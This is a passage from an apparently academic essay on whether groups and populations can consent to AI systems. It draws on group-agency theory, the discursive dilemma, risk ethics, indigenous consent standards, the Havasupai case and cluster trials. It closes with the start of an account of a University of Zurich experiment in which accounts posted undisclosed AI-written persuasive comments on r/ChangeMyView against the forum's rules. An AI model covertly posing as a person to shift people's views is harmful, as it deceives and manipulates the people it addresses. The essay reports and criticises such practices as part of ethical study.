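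List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defines an agent as anything that has beliefs about how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of its beliefs. Even a thermostat arguably qualifies. To be responsible for what it does, an agent must also be able to make and follow moral judgements, have access to the relevant information, and control its own choices. These conditions closely resemble the requirements that a patient's consent be competent, informed and voluntary. List argues that well-organised groups, such as companies and states, can meet the conditions for responsibility, but a random collection of people, such as pedestrians whose movements happen to cause a stampede, cannot.

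An organisation that is capable of consenting also needs a claim of its own to waive. List gives a qualified "no" to whether responsible groups should have rights of their own. But a group can have a claim to waive without having rights like a person's, for example when a village owns a common or a university controls its archive.

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) explains how people form such an agent. He starts with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but they are not yet a group agent, because the way they are organised doesn't determine what they would do if there were a life raft, or if the child were on a cliff. A group agent can pursue its goals in varied circumstances. Its members must also go along with what the group requires of them and accept a voice that speaks for it.

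That voice could belong to a single spokesperson, as Thomas Hobbes suggested. An authorised spokesperson cannot be wrong about what a group thinks in the way an ordinary reporter can, because the group comes to intend something when she says it does. For groups, this largely settles the dispute about whether consent is a state of mind or a communicated act. An individual may silently waive a claim, as Renzo's father perhaps does when he watches his son take the money, but a group can hardly do so, because it has no intention to waive anything until someone speaks for it.

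Once a group has such a voice, others can rely on it. Pettit distinguishes reporting an intention from pledging one. Someone who reports an intention can later say that they misread their own mind or changed it, but a pledge rules out both excuses. Groups can make pledges, and they have reason to keep them if they want people to deal with them in future. This matters to a company that needs permission to last long enough to build something. But people can normally withdraw consent, so a group's pledge not to withdraw it for ten years is closer to signing a contract.

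Pettit adds that members of a group must knowingly play their part, but need not do so voluntarily. Someone who takes a factory job because the alternative is starvation still helps to make up the company. A group can therefore be an agent, and speak with authority, even though many of its members had no acceptable alternative to membership. Its consent may be valid for what belongs to the group, but we can learn little from it about what those members have agreed to.

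*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) raises a puzzle about Pettit's theory. A set of people is supposed to become an agent by starting to reason collectively, but that looks like a step only an existing agent could take. Pettit's emphasis on individual acquiescence suggests that no earlier group decision is necessary. For example, someone drafts a constitution for a chess club, others join one by one knowing its terms, and the club exists once enough of them follow it. But this also means that an outsider cannot create the group for them. If a company appoints a spokesperson for people who have never heard of her, she does not speak for them.

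### When a majority contradicts itself

Few groups want one person to decide everything, so an obvious alternative is to let the majority speak for the group. Majority rule can go wrong even if every member is reasonable. Suppose three people have to decide whether their group consents to an AI system. They agree that the group should consent if and only if the system is safe enough and its benefits are fairly shared.

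| | Safe enough? | Benefits fairly shared? | So we consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. Two of the three think the system is safe enough, two think the benefits are fairly shared, and two think the group should refuse. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, because the group may have to choose between following the majority on every question and holding a consistent position.

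The result depends on which questions the group votes on. If it votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from them, it consents, even though two of its three members are against. If it votes only on the conclusion, it refuses. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore choose the outcome without changing anyone's mind. A company that wanted a yes would ask separately about safety and fairness. Three million people divided in the same proportions would produce the same contradiction. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that similar contradictions can arise under roughly any procedure that settles the group's view on each question only from the members' views on it.

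Pettit's remedy is a straw vote. The group treats each vote as provisional and checks whether it is consistent with the earlier ones. If it isn't, the members discuss which of the votes to give up. Here they would stop after voting against consent, and could then either consent after all or conclude that the system is not safe enough or that the benefits are not fairly shared. Each option commits the group to a position that a majority of its members had rejected, which is why Pettit says a group has to construct its voice and cannot just read it off from the votes. If nobody gives way, the members fail to form an agent and may have to disband.

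Until they agree, the safest rule is that the group has not consented, because an unresolved vote gives nobody permission. This removes the advantage of writing the ballot, but it leaves the company unsure what to fix, since a majority is already satisfied with both the system's safety and its terms. The company would have to look at individual answers. Making the system safer might win over Chloe, fairer terms might win over Ben, and winning over either one would create a majority for consent.

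### When members disagree about their own good

A straw vote is for people who want to act as one, but decisions often affect people who have no such aim and who disagree about something that matters deeply to each of them. Jonathan Parry's *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (2017) examines this problem in a case where a state considers using force to protect an ethnic group in another country from serious abuses. If 70 per cent of the group want the intervention and 30 per cent refuse it, has the group consented? What if only 20 per cent want it? Parry argues that a divided group cannot consent or refuse in any straightforward sense, because each member has a will of their own.

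In his simpler cases, an attacker is sawing through the cable of a lift, and a passer-by could save the people inside by shooting him. If the only passenger is a committed pacifist who refuses to be saved by violence, Parry thinks the passer-by should not shoot. But if there are five passengers, and four refuse while one wants to live, it seems clearly permissible to shoot despite the majority's refusal. The four may decide whether saving their own lives justifies a killing, but they may not decide that for the fifth.

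Parry rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that refusals hardly matter in groups because one willing person is enough to justify a rescue. He argues that each of us can stop other people from using our own good as a reason for what they do. If the pacifist refuses to be saved, the benefit to him no longer counts in favour of shooting. His refusal makes little difference when only the attacker is harmed and another passenger wants to be rescued, but it can be decisive when the rescue also harms innocent people. Suppose, using an invented threshold, that at least five lives must be saved to justify the death of one bystander. The passer-by may go ahead if all five passengers accept the rescue, but not if one refuses, because then only four lives count. How much consent is enough therefore depends on the size of the group, how many refuse, and how much harm the rescue does to others,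 so no fixed percentage could be right for every case.

This seems harsh on the four passengers who wanted to live. Parry considers and rejects the objection that the fifth has a duty to accept the rescue for their sake. The best case for his view is that the bystander's death needs a justification, and the refuser's life cannot serve as one. Someone who thinks four lives could justify the bystander's death can keep Parry's principle and choose a lower threshold.

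Another of Parry's cases is closer to a shared default. Dave needs a medicine that comes as a gas, and the doctor can treat him only by filling the whole ward with it. Bob, in the next bed, has religious objections to breathing it. Parry thinks the doctor may well be permitted to release the gas for Dave's sake, but that she could not force it on Bob for his own good, even to save his life. Similarly, a company might justify changing a default by the benefits to users who want the change, but not by the benefits to those who knowingly refuse it. But Parry is concerned with threats to basic interests such as life and limb, and he leaves open whether a majority could decide for everyone when less is at stake.

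The motives of those who say yes also matter. Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, considers public health rules that restrict everyone's options. He treats group consent as a metaphor, and asks when we may treat a group *as if* it had consented. Suppose most people vote to ban an unhealthy habit they rarely indulge in, purely for the good of the minority who enjoy it. Grill argues that this does not look like a group regulating itself, however large the majority. But ignoring such altruistic votes does not work either. He describes a community of 24 people in which 20 addicted gamblers want a gambling ban for their own sake, and supposes that a group consents if 70 per cent of its members do so out of self-interest. This community consents, with 83 per cent. If five people who rarely gamble move in and support the ban out of kindness, the figure falls to 69 per cent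 and the group no longer consents, although the number of objectors has not changed. The same difficulty would arise if users of a chatbot voted to remove a feature that most of them never used.

### Five groups, from a nation to a user base

Suppose a company wants to train an assistant on a group's records and then offer it to the members. The kind of group strongly affects whose permission the company needs.

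A self-governing indigenous nation fits all three readings. If the nation holds an archive of recorded songs and stories, its government can license the archive on the nation's behalf, which is corporate consent. Members who never recorded anything also have a stake in what happens to their stories, as the membership reading requires, and the nation can insist on taking part in later decisions about the assistant. International law offers some support for this. *Consultation, Consent, and the Silencing of Indigenous Communities* explains that the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples treats consultation and consent as collective rights, which call for the group itself to speak. Lupin and Townsend, in *Indigenous collective Rights to Consultation and representative Speech*, note that the Declaration expects indigenous peoples to act through "their own representative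 institutions" but that the conditions of representation are unclear. Even so, a company cannot just pick the official most likely to agree. The nation's consent also would not replace that of a living singer whose voice is in the archive. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* holds that, in research there, a community's consent may be a precondition for asking individuals but does not replace theirs.

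A town is also an agent, at least through its council, which owns property and signs contracts. The council can let the company use its planning records. It also has political authority over residents, but Grill warns against confusing a democratic decision with group consent, which is supposed to provide a more substantial justification. The membership reading fits a close-knit town better than a large city whose residents have little in common besides living there. People also disagree about how far leaders may speak for residents. In interviews for *Consent Requirements for Testing Health Policies*, most experts in Germany thought that elected representatives could approve a health policy experiment if its benefits outweighed its risks. Experts in Tanzania preferred the population and its leaders to consent jointly, to prevent undue political influence. In the Yoruba community, 80 per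 cent of the researchers and three of the four elders interviewed thought that individuals could decide for themselves, regardless of what the ruler approved.

Towns and villages are often small enough for the participatory reading to work in practice. *A qualitative study using traditional community assemblies to investigate community perspectives* reports such a procedure, as described by people in western Kenya. Scientists would first approach a village elder, who would call a public assembly, known as a *baraza*. There the scientists would explain the project and answer questions, and then the community, rather than the elder alone, would try to reach agreement.

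A school can sign a contract for software, but the records most useful to the company would probably be the pupils' essays. The head teacher's approval is only gatekeeper permission, meaning permission from someone with authority over a group, which does not replace the members' own consent. Pupils usually have to attend school, so they illustrate Pettit's point that a group can act even if its members did not join voluntarily. Many are also too young to consent, so their parents would have to decide for them. The membership reading has some force, because an assistant that reports suspected cheating could damage trust throughout a class, including for children whose parents opted them out. The participatory reading fits best, because pupils, parents and teachers could help decide what the assistant is for, try it in one class and stop if it goes badly. Even a child too young to give valid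 consent can say that the assistant makes her afraid to ask questions.

A moderated online forum is a borderline agent. It has a purpose and rules, and its moderators adapt to new situations, such as when spammers change tactics. Members who post on the forum arguably accept the moderators' authority over what appears there. The moderators can therefore allow or forbid an AI account, but they cannot waive a member's claim not to be deceived by it. This limit matters for an experiment that researchers ran on a Reddit forum without asking its members. Moderators also don't normally own the posts that a company would want for training. How well the membership reading fits depends on the forum. People in a support group for a rare illness may rely on each other's candour and lose something together if outsiders start harvesting their posts, while people who swap tips about printers lose much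 less. Moderators can also invite members to discuss a proposal, but this would miss former members whose old posts are still there.

The worldwide users of one chatbot lack most of what these groups have. They have no common goal, no procedure for deciding anything and no spokesperson, so they resemble List's pedestrians more than a village. The people on Pettit's beach were closer to being an agent, since they acted together. The main obstacle is that users have not accepted anyone as their representative. Size and turnover matter less, because states have many millions of members and survive constant changes in membership. Users could form an association with elected officers, but it would speak only for those who joined. The company cannot speak for them either, since it is the party asking for permission.

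The membership reading works little better. Being one of ChatGPT's many users is rarely an important part of a person's life, even if ChatGPT itself is. The reading could apply to smaller groups of users who share a language, an illness or a strong attachment to one model, but these groups would have separate interests, and their consent would not be consent from all users.

One response is to look for a group other than the users. *Collective consent in networks* (2021), a conference abstract about social media, argues that consent by a group agent is generally unsuitable for social media data, because data about users also expose other people and because informed consent would require the group to know too much. It concludes that the only suitable group would be democratic society as a whole, and recommends distributed consent, supported by legislation. Society as a whole at least includes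 the non-users who are affected. But a chatbot used worldwide serves many societies, some of them undemocratic, and no institution represents them all.

One can define a kind of collective consent without a group agent. In the model from *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), each person reports how much she values each option and which options she finds acceptable, and a rule then determines which options society accepts. The rule may accept several options or none, and it leaves the final choice for later. The researchers say readers can replace "consent" with "approval" without misunderstanding them. "Approval" is probably the better word when the options are a chatbot's defaults, because the calculation could show which defaults people would tolerate but would not waive the claims of anyone who had not agreed to be bound by it.

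That leaves the participatory reading, which fits the chatbot best because it does not require users to be an agent or to share an identity. A company could involve users and affected non-users in choosing a default, testing it and deciding whether to keep it. It could not involve them all directly, so some people would have to take part on behalf of the rest, and the company would need to explain why those people were entitled to. Even a good procedure would permit less than an individual's consent does. It could give the company a fair basis for choosing between defaults that wrong nobody, such as shorter or longer answers, but it could not permit the company to read the private messages of someone who had said no.

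## Vetoes, majorities and people who refuse

The members of a population will rarely all agree, however they take part in a decision. If consent worked for populations as it does for patients, one refusal would stop a new default for everybody. If a majority can outvote the people who refuse, the default goes ahead against some people's will, so it needs a justification other than their consent.

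The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that engineers, planners and companies should not apply medicine's practice of informed consent to groups. They cannot say exactly who belongs to an affected group, and every member would hold a veto. His most important objection was that asking for consent means presenting a finished proposal to people who should have helped to develop it and its alternatives.

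### One refusal in a thousand

*Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), a study of technologies that developers test in public, gives two reasons why it can be hard to say who is affected. Sometimes people disagree about who counts as affected. In other cases the definition is clear, but nobody can know in advance whom it will cover. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road near Tempe, Arizona. Everyone who used the roads where the car drove was part of that test, and Uber could not have listed them beforehand. A chatbot company can list most of its users, because they have accounts, but it has no list of the people those users write to or talk about.

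Suppose a company could list everyone, and each person had a 0.999 probability of agreeing to an update, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* people agree would be 0.999 to the power of *n*.

| People asked | Chance that all agree | Expected refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% (about 1 in 22,000) | 10 |
| 1.2 billion | effectively zero | 1.2 million |

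For 1.2 billion people to have an even chance of agreeing unanimously, each person's chance of refusing could be no more than about one in 1.7 billion.

In reality people influence each other, which makes unanimity more likely. If the 1,000 people lived in 100 households of ten that always gave the same answer, the chance of unanimity would rise from 37 to 90 per cent. But this barely helps with a billion people, because they would still form 100 million households.

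Vetoes can also block each other. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) calls the result "a society of stalemates", because when every option carries some risk, someone is entitled to stop each one. For example, an update might close a security hole but break a tool that some blind users rely on. Those users could veto the update, and anyone whose data was exposed could veto leaving the hole open. Keeping the old version until everyone agrees on a new one favours whoever prefers the old version, even though not everyone agreed to that one either.

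Hansson's complaint about finished proposals would apply even if nobody had a veto. Suppose a company asks 100 users to accept or reject a chatbot that keeps notes on everything they tell it. Sixty accept because they are tired of repeating themselves. Ninety of the 100 would have preferred a chatbot that keeps only the notes they ask for, but the company didn't offer one. A majority has then accepted an option that at most ten users would have chosen first.

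None of this rules out consent between a company and a single customer or employee, as Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn point out with reference to Hansson in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (2016). They study consent to the risks of nanomaterials and find that it depends heavily on the relationship between the parties. An employee who depends on her employer has less room to reflect on a risk and refuse it, and reflection cannot make up for a lack of alternatives.

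### A smaller group that answers for the rest

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger tried to preserve informed consent for large groups in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. They compared engineering to testing new drugs, but on the scale of a whole society. *Entering the Social Experiment* (Fisher and Lightner, 2009) explains that, for Martin and Schinzinger, the public has a right to enter this experiment knowingly, and engineers should advise people as a doctor does when prescribing a drug with possible side effects.

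If nobody can readily identify the individuals, the textbook sets two conditions instead. Someone must widely publish the information a rational person would need, in a form people can understand. Then a group must consent as a proxy, and its members must resemble the wider public in their interests, concerns and exposure to risk. Because the proxies would bear the risk themselves, they would have good reason to turn down a bad deal.

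The textbook doesn't make clear whether the proxies must all agree, and van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, finds a problem with either answer. Requiring unanimity seems too strict, because one person can still block something that would greatly benefit society. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent. The outvoted proxies have said no, and so presumably would many of the people they resemble.

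A unanimous answer could also be a matter of luck. Suppose that 5 per cent of a population object to an update and that the proxies are a random sample. A group of 12 has a 54 per cent chance of containing no objectors, while a group of 100 has less than a 1 per cent chance, so the size of the group could decide the outcome. If the population were ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and all 12 proxies agreed, 60 million people would count as having consented to an update they object to.

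The proposal calls for proxy groups of people with similar interests, so the objectors could have a group of their own. The same dilemma would then arise between groups instead of individuals. Each group has a veto if all must agree, and the groups that refuse are outvoted if a majority is enough.

Van de Poel also doubts that the necessary information always exists, because some risks of a new technology are unknown until people use it. Fisher and Lightner add that doctors study how the body works, but engineers do not study how societies change, so they are poorly prepared to warn of social side effects. Spruit and colleagues, who include van de Poel, are less pessimistic in their paper on nanomaterials. They argue that volunteers in drug trials also face unknown risks, and that their consent can be valid if researchers talk openly about what they do not know.

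### New technology as an experiment on society

Van de Poel proposes keeping the comparison with experiments but no longer treating consent as the test. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental when it appeared, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Introducing an experimental technology is an experiment on society even if nobody calls it one, so he asks how to run the experiment responsibly.

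He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to change but nobody knows what it will do to society. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel therefore favours introducing it gradually, watching for harm and being willing to stop. To find out what else a responsible experiment requires, he went through three codes for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule. He adapted their rules into 16 conditions for new technologies. The first nine mostly concern avoiding harm, producing benefits and making clear who is responsible for what. The other seven bear most directly on consent and on minorities:

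10. The people subject to the experiment receive information about it.
11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it.
12. Subjects can influence every stage: setting up, carrying out, monitoring, evaluating, adapting and stopping the experiment.
13. Subjects can withdraw.
14. Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or particularly benefit from the technology, or some combination of these.
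15. The possible hazards and benefits fall fairly on different people.
16. Any harm is reversible or, if that is impossible, the people harmed receive compensation.

Van de Poel calls the approval in condition 11 "a form of collective consent", using the phrase narrowly to mean approval by a democratic body. He accepts that such approval could lead to a tyranny of the majority, in which a few people make unacceptable sacrifices for everyone else. The remaining conditions are meant to stop a majority from approving an experiment that puts all the risk on a group that gets none of the benefit, ignores the needs of children, or leaves the injured to pay for their own injuries.

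### Testing the conditions on a chatbot update

Suppose a company plans to update its chatbot so that, by default, it keeps notes on every conversation and uses them in later ones. Helen, who uses the chatbot, will no longer have to explain her situation each time. But she also asks it how to help her brother Peter with his depression, so the chatbot will keep notes on Peter, who has never used it.

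*Information.* The company can easily inform Helen. Before it starts keeping notes, it can show her a message about what it will store, for how long, who can read it and what the company has not yet been able to test. Peter will not see the message. To inform him, the company would have to find out who he is and how to reach him, which might intrude on him more than the notes do.

It is less clear which body should approve the update. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) offers a model from schools and universities. When a teacher keeps full control of an AI tool, an ethics committee and a local advisory council are enough. When the software takes over some of the teacher's control, either body can refer the case to a public committee, and when no teacher oversees the software, both must do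 so. The idea comes partly from American biosafety committees, which can pass high-risk proposals to a national body that holds public hearings. Nobody has yet tested the procedure for AI in education, and it would require a new public committee.

A similar system could let a chatbot company correct errors on its own but require it to seek public approval before keeping notes on people's private lives. But a committee in one country has no authority over users in another. The company could release the note-keeping feature only where a legitimate body has approved it, since companies can offer different features in different countries. People under undemocratic governments would then go without the feature, or the company would have to release it there without that approval.

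*Influence.* Dekker and colleagues suggest an advisory committee with at least one member from each type of person in the experiment, such as a student and a teacher. Here the committee would also need someone in Peter's position. The condition also covers monitoring and stopping the experiment, so the committee would need to help decide which harms the company looks for and be able to get the feature switched off. A button for rating answers would not be enough. If the committee met before the company had settled the design, it would also answer Hansson's complaint about finished proposals.

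*Withdrawal.* Helen could stop using the chatbot, but Mollen explains that this is a poor form of withdrawal because it makes her accept or reject two things together. Mollen calls such options "coupled". For example, researchers in the Netherlands tested coloured street lighting, meant to reduce aggression, in a popular nightlife street. Before the test, people could choose separately whether to go to the street and whether to take part in research on lighting. During the test, they had to do both or neither. The company can uncouple Helen's options by letting her turn off the notes, delete the old ones and keep the rest of the service, but Peter has nothing to switch off.

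*Protection for vulnerable people.* The company could leave the feature off for children. People with memory problems might be vulnerable too, but they might also benefit from it more than anyone else, so excluding them might not be in their interest. The condition allows the company to include them with extra protection, such as letting a carer they trust check the notes.

Helen gets a more convenient chatbot and accepts some risk to her privacy. Peter bears a similar risk and gets little in return, except perhaps that his sister receives better advice. Even if 99 per cent of users liked the update, their approval wouldn't make this distribution fairer.

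*Reversibility.* The company can delete its notes, but if someone steals and publishes them first, nobody can make Peter's depression private again. He would then be owed compensation, provided he could trace the leak.

The update therefore serves its users fairly well, but it fails Peter on information, withdrawal and fairness. Starting with 1,000 volunteers would help the company learn whether the notes are accurate, and each volunteer could give ordinary individual consent. The volunteers' relatives would still be in Peter's position, but there would be far fewer of them.

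The European Union's AI Act already has similar requirements for some trials of high-risk AI systems outside the laboratory. According to Mollen, they include a testing plan, a time limit, protection for vulnerable groups, informed consent from subjects and a way to reverse the system's decisions. An ordinary update to a chatbot already on the market would not usually count as such a trial.

### What people who refuse are owed

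Suppose the company improves its plan and a public body approves it. Some users still object, and so does Peter when his sister tells him about the notes. They might be owed a way out, an exemption, compensation or at least a reason they could accept.

A user who exits gives up the chatbot, while a user with an exemption keeps it without the notes. If the company can provide exemptions cheaply, it has little excuse for offering only exit. If exemptions are impossible, exit matters more, and the company should make leaving easier, for example by letting people take their saved conversations to a competitor.

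People who are affected by an AI system but don't use it can rarely opt out. Peter could avoid the notes only if he stopped confiding in his sister. People in Tempe could have avoided Uber's test only by staying off the roads, and the public there had not been told about it. It is unreasonable to expect people to give up ordinary activities to escape a product they never chose.

An exemption is more promising. The company could design the feature to leave out health details and other sensitive facts about third parties. This would protect Peter without identifying him, whereas informing him or keeping a register of people who do not want to appear in anyone's notes would require the company to know who they are. Helen would have to explain Peter's situation again, and the filter would sometimes fail. No filter could exempt people from wider effects, such as a change in which jobs are available.

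People who can neither leave nor be exempted may still be owed something. In *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, Hansson and Peterson (2001) argue that whoever overrides a person's right not to be exposed to a risk still has other duties. These may include compensating people, communicating with them, improving the activity, learning more about its dangers and having an appropriate attitude. In *On the application of rights-based moral theories to siting controversies*, Peterson and Hansson (2004) apply these duties to people who live near a planned industrial plant. The duties also suit AI companies, which can investigate how often a harm occurs, tell people what they find and change the product even when they cannot exempt someone from the risk.

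Compensation is often hard to deliver. France tested nuclear weapons in the Algerian Sahara around 1960 and officially accepted responsibility for the consequences only in 2010. By then, as Mollen recounts, many of the victims had died or were difficult to identify. A company that cannot list the people it affects could pay into a fund instead, but people can claim from a fund only if they know they were harmed and what harmed them.

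Compensation also seems insufficient if the company had no good reason to expose someone to the risk. Hansson tries to define a good reason by refining a rule in steps. A rule that allows any risk outweighed by its benefits to society would let a company endanger one person for another's profit. Requiring that the benefits to the person at risk outweigh the risk is too strict, since it would ban most driving. He then allows risks that people impose on each other to their mutual benefit, as drivers do. The exchange can also be less direct. For example, you might live near a factory that makes products I use, while I live near one that makes products you use.

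Even a system that benefits everyone can be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class lives comfortably while the other does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule therefore allows exposing a person to a risk only if the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The company must justify exposing Peter in particular, and cannot just show that the total benefits exceed the total risks.

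If Peter used a similar chatbot and told it about Helen, the arrangement might pass, as driving does. If he avoids chatbots, the company would need to show that he benefits from the system in some other way, and convenience for his sister is a weak candidate. But Peter could have a reason to accept the arrangement without having accepted it. Hansson also doubts that asking what people would hypothetically accept can settle such questions, because reasonable people differ in how cautious they are. Two people could know the same facts about the notes and still disagree about whether the risk was worth it.

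### Authority without consent

Perhaps we should say that a good decision here has legitimate authority, instead of looking for consent. For example, a parliament might hold public hearings and then pass a law that allows chatbots to keep notes, with strict protections for third parties. George, who uses a chatbot, might have campaigned against the law and lost.

There is a strong case that nobody needs George's consent. Somebody has to decide the rules, and leaving them unchanged would also have been a decision that helped some people and hurt others. The vote treated George as everyone else's equal, since a veto would have let him decide for them. The protections stop the majority from shifting the burdens onto him, and he can campaign to repeal the law. Saying that he consented through parliament would be misleading, because he openly refused to agree. Van de Poel allows for this view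 when he suggests that a majority decision by proxies might be justified as a way of respecting autonomy, even if it is not informed consent.

This seems right about the rules for a shared default. But George still lacks a patient's power to say no. He can influence the decision, but he cannot keep his own claim in place when others outvote him. If he changes his mind about a law he once supported, he has to wait for parliament to change its mind too.

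The difference also affects which duties remain afterwards. A patient who freely accepts a known risk has waived her claim against being exposed to it. If parliament overrides George's claim, the duties that Hansson and Peterson describe remain, and the company may still owe him an explanation, further research or compensation. Calling the vote "consent" would make those duties too easy to forget. If Peter lives abroad, he had no vote, so the parliament's authority does not extend to him even though the notes do.

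A legislature can still sometimes override a refusal in a private matter. Many countries require people to answer census questions, and most of us accept this because the information serves an important public purpose and the law limits what officials may do with it. Keeping Peter's medical history in the notes would save Helen the trouble of repeating herself, but that is not an important public purpose. The company should either get his permission or leave his medical history out.

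## Communities that were asked, and one that was not

Governments, doctors and researchers already ask whole communities for permission in some situations. Their procedures differ in who speaks for the community, whether a refusal stops the project, and what members can still decide for themselves.

### Indigenous peoples and the question of a veto

The best-known standard is free, prior and informed consent, which appears throughout the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 2007. Nobody may pressure a people into agreeing, the request must come before the decision, and the people must know what they are agreeing to. They give or withhold consent through their own representative institutions.

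Whether a refusal is binding depends on what the state wants to do. Article 10 forbids relocating indigenous peoples without their consent, and Article 29 requires states to keep hazardous materials off their land unless those peoples agree. For new laws, and for projects such as mines and dams, Articles 19 and 32 only require states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. Governments and indigenous peoples have long disagreed about what that phrase requires.

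On the weaker reading, a state must make a real effort to get consent but may go ahead without it. The United States took this view when it endorsed the Declaration in 2010, after voting against it three years earlier. On the stronger reading, a state may not go ahead if the people refuse. In 2009, James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on the rights of indigenous peoples, took a position between the two. He denied that the Declaration creates a general veto, but argued that the more a project affects a people, the stronger the presumption against going ahead without their consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had already ruled in 2007, in a case against Suriname, that large projects with a major impact on the Saramaka people's territory needed their consent.

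The weaker reading describes consultation rather than consent. If surgeons only had to *try* to obtain a patient's consent, they could operate on her after she refused. Unlike a surgeon, a state claims authority over the territory, but many indigenous peoples never accepted that authority, so the state can hardly rely on it to settle the dispute. Anaya's sliding scale seems the most defensible view, as long as the state is not the only judge of how serious the impact is.

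The Declaration also protects each person's life, liberty and physical and mental integrity, so a people's council cannot agree to a medical experiment on a member who refuses. The council can, however, accept or refuse a mine on everyone's behalf. A member who opposes a mine the council has approved can object through the people's own institutions but cannot veto it.

### What the Havasupai consent forms left out

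The Havasupai are a people of about 650 who live in the Grand Canyon. In 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the tribe, which had a high rate of diabetes. More than 200 people gave samples, and many understood the research to be about diabetes. The form they signed allowed much broader research into the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration.

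Carletta Tilousi, who had given blood, found out in 2003 when she attended a student's presentation at the university. The tribe banned the university's researchers from its land, and members sued. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and to return the remaining samples. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the research had wronged anyone.

Part of the complaint concerned individual consent. People who gave blood for diabetes research had not knowingly agreed to a study of schizophrenia, and a clearer form would have solved that problem. But the migration research suggested that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia, while the Havasupai hold that their people originated in the canyon. The research on inbreeding could also stigmatise everyone in the tribe. Both lines of research affected the roughly 400 members who had given no blood. Even if every donor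 had understood and welcomed the new studies, nobody would have asked these other members.

It is less clear that a people has a claim against true findings about its past. A historian who discovers something awkward in a public archive does not need permission to publish it. The Havasupai had a stronger claim than the subjects of such a history, because the researchers depended on blood that the tribe's members could have withheld. The forms gave the tribal council no chance to decide on the new studies. If the researchers had asked the council, it could have refused them, or agreed to the one on schizophrenia and ruled out the one on migration.

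### Trials that assign a whole village

In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomly assign treatments to whole villages, schools or hospitals, rather than to individual patients as in an ordinary medical trial. Sometimes they have no alternative, since they cannot chlorinate a shared well for half of the people who drink from it. In other cases they want to know what happens when everybody gets the treatment. An American trial published in 2013 assigned 43 hospitals to different ways of preventing infections in intensive care. In one group, staff washed every patient with antiseptic and treated their noses with an antibiotic ointment, and bloodstream infections fell by 44 per cent. The trial covered about 74,000 patients, and ethics committees waived the requirement for individual consent.

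Charles Weijer and colleagues published the main ethical guidance for cluster randomized trials, the Ottawa Statement, in 2012. If a trial may substantially affect a cluster's interests, and a gatekeeper has legitimate authority to decide for the cluster, researchers need the gatekeeper's permission. They should also consult the cluster's members. A gatekeeper may not consent on behalf of individuals, and an ethics committee may waive individual consent only if the trial would otherwise be unfeasible and poses no more than minimal risk. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences included similar rules on gatekeepers in its 2016 guidelines.

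A gatekeeper such as a village head can therefore keep the village out of a trial, but if she agrees to it, the researchers still have to ask the villagers. Each villager can decline a blood test or a questionnaire, but not chlorine in the only well. Users of a shared AI system are in a similar position when a company tests a default that they cannot switch off.

### Patients who cannot answer

Someone whose heart has stopped cannot consent to a trial of a new way to restart it, and there may be no time to find a relative. Since 1996 an American regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed some emergency trials without individual consent. It applies only when the patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, the trial offers the patient a prospect of direct benefit, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance.

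Before the trial, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. They must also publicly disclose the plan, its risks and its expected benefits, and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data.

Researchers consult the community, but an institutional review board, the American term for a research ethics committee, makes the decision. Researchers typically hold meetings or survey residents, and the board then considers what they heard. It can demand changes or reject the trial, but no particular amount of opposition obliges it to do so. Individuals keep some control, because a relative can object if researchers reach them in time, and patients who recover can stop taking part.

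A trial of PolyHeme in the mid-2000s showed how weak these protections were. Ambulance crews gave the experimental blood substitute to badly injured patients, and residents who objected could wear a blue bracelet. But this protected only people who had heard of the trial, thought they might end up in it, and were wearing the bracelet when they were injured. Critics also objected that patients could keep receiving PolyHeme for up to 12 hours, even after they reached a hospital that had real blood and the emergency that had justified skipping consent was partly over.

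### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich did not ask the r/ChangeMyView community before posting AI-written comments there. r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum, with about 3.8 million members in 2025, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. The forum's rules forbade bots and undisclosed AI-generated content. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments and received 137 deltas between November 2024 and March 2025.

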